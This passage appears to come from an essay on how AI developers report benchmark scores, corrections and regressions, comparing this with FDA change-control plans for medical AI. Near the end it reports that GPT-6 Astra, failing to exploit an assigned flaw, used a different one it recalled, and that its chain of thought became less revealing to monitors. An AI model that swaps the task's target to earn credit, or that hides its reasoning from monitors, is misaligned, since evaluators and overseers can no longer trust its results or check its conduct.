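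Developers also correct scores after publication. In September, OpenAI replaced Astra's HealthBench scores because of a configuration error, but its change log doesn't give the old values. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes old values, even for a correction from 70.7% to 70.6% on one test. Anthropic also reran 11 flagged solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, a net loss of three correct answers out of 1,266 questions. Such a small correction hardly matters to a customer, but readers can check that when a developer publishes both values.

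Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins with gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and office work. Anthropic then says that Opus 5 isn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its strongest generally available model at the time. The second comparison is useful to anyone choosing between current models, who may not need to know how much Opus has improved.

Independent evaluators can test several developers' models in the same way, but they also have to choose a set-up. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On GPQA Diamond, one open model scored from 74% to 80% with different prompts and temperature settings. With only 198 questions, these differences weren't statistically significant, and Epoch saw similar variation between runs with identical settings.

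Epoch released the data from its comparison of companies that host open models and described why runs failed. Some hosts limited the number of requests, some cut answers short, and others allowed less text than they advertised. Epoch dropped hosts whose text limit was too low for the test and named some of them. Its description is similar to the table of reasons in the sample report, but the article gives no count for each reason.

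### The FDA's rules for medical AI

None of these developers has to publish a fixed set of figures before replacing a model. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. Alternatively, the manufacturer can submit a plan for future updates, called a predetermined change control plan, together with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

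The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will test it and what results it must achieve. It also compares the benefits and risks of the changed device with those of the original, and considers the combined effect of several changes. This helps to catch small losses that build up across updates. If an update fails the agreed tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

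Each device manufacturer proposes its own criteria for acceptable regressions, and the FDA decides whether they are good enough. A developer of general-purpose models could copy the most useful part of this process, setting the criteria before seeing the results. The rest would be harder to copy, because a device has a stated medical purpose, while a chatbot's users may ask it for almost anything.

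### What outsiders can recompute

If developers don't publish task-level results, outsiders can sometimes get them from public archives. Stanford's AIMS lab has released 67,000 results on SWE-bench Verified, one for each of 134 models or agents on each of the 500 tasks. Anyone can use these to make a fourfold table of passes and failures for any two models or agents. They can also leave out the same tasks for both, such as the 23 that OpenAI excluded, or calculate separate scores for each software project.

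The lab also fits a Rasch model, a standard method for analysing exams, to the results. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty *z*, and estimates the chance of success as *p* = σ(θ − *z*), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. On results not used in the fitting, a random success gets a higher estimated chance than a random failure 94% of the time.

That is accurate, but a Rasch model isn't suited to finding regressions. It assumes that an AI model with higher ability has a better chance on every task, so it can't represent an update that makes the AI model better at maths but worse at law. An outsider could look for tasks that an able model fails despite a high predicted chance of success. With one result per task, though, it would be hard to tell a real weakness from bad luck.

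Xu and Wu's archive is better for this because it has 50 responses per model to each task. It contains the full text of every response, with the request settings, time, token count and the model name the service reported. An outsider can change the 20-point threshold for a regression, write a more lenient grader or compare costs without paying for new runs. This will still be possible after OpenAI retires the models.

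On olympiad maths problems, GPT-5.6 Sol used about half as many tokens per question as GPT-5.4 (4,211 against 8,098) and scored 3.2 points higher. On the instruction-following test, it used 36% more tokens than GPT-5.5 and scored 3.9 points lower.

The times matter because Xu and Wu tested the three models one after another. If OpenAI's service slowly changed during those two weeks, the change could look like a difference between models. An outsider can check whether each model's results drifted during its own part of the test, but can't tell from the archive how reliable the service was. Xu and Wu retried failed requests until they succeeded, so their final table has no API errors.

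### Objections to fuller reporting

Developers have a good reason to withhold a benchmark's tasks and answers. If these are online, future models may train on them and then score higher than their ability warrants. A developer can still publish each task's result under a code number that stays the same from one model to the next. Readers can then count fixes, regressions and exclusions, though an outside auditor would need the tasks themselves to judge whether a failed task was fair. Publishing full responses is riskier, because they often contain the answer. Xu and Wu's archive may end up in training data, which would make those 900 tasks less useful for testing later models.

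Repeated runs cost money, and even Epoch AI ran each test only four times, instead of the usual 8 to 32, when it tested hosts on GPQA Diamond. The cost depends mostly on the kind of task. Xu and Wu's 135,000 runs used about 230 million tokens, roughly 1% of what Claude Sonnet 5 used on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where each task can take hours. Fifty runs per task are affordable for exam questions but not for long agent tasks. Agent developers can still repeat the tasks where a failure would be severe and those that appear to have regressed, and say that the other results come from a single run.

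A longer report also gives companies more numbers to choose from. From the sample report, the developer could quote the 5.7-point gain, and a competitor could quote the 20-point loss. Naming the main measure in advance makes selective quoting easier to spot but doesn't prevent it.

A company that publishes only one number can still quote selectively, because it chooses the benchmark. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In the system card, OpenAI explains that each flaw gets full credit if any of five attempts succeeds completely, and that the score may be inflated because Astra had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different one.

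Attention to regressions doesn't have to block progress, because a developer can report a regression and still release the model. A strict ban on regressions would block progress, since nearly every update breaks something. OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was less revealing but released the model anyway, arguing that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. OpenAI has also said that it won't accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence that its models are safe. This kind of rule is sensible because it allows some loss in return for other improvements. But OpenAI hasn't said what the limit is, so nobody outside the company can check whether the next model exceeds it.
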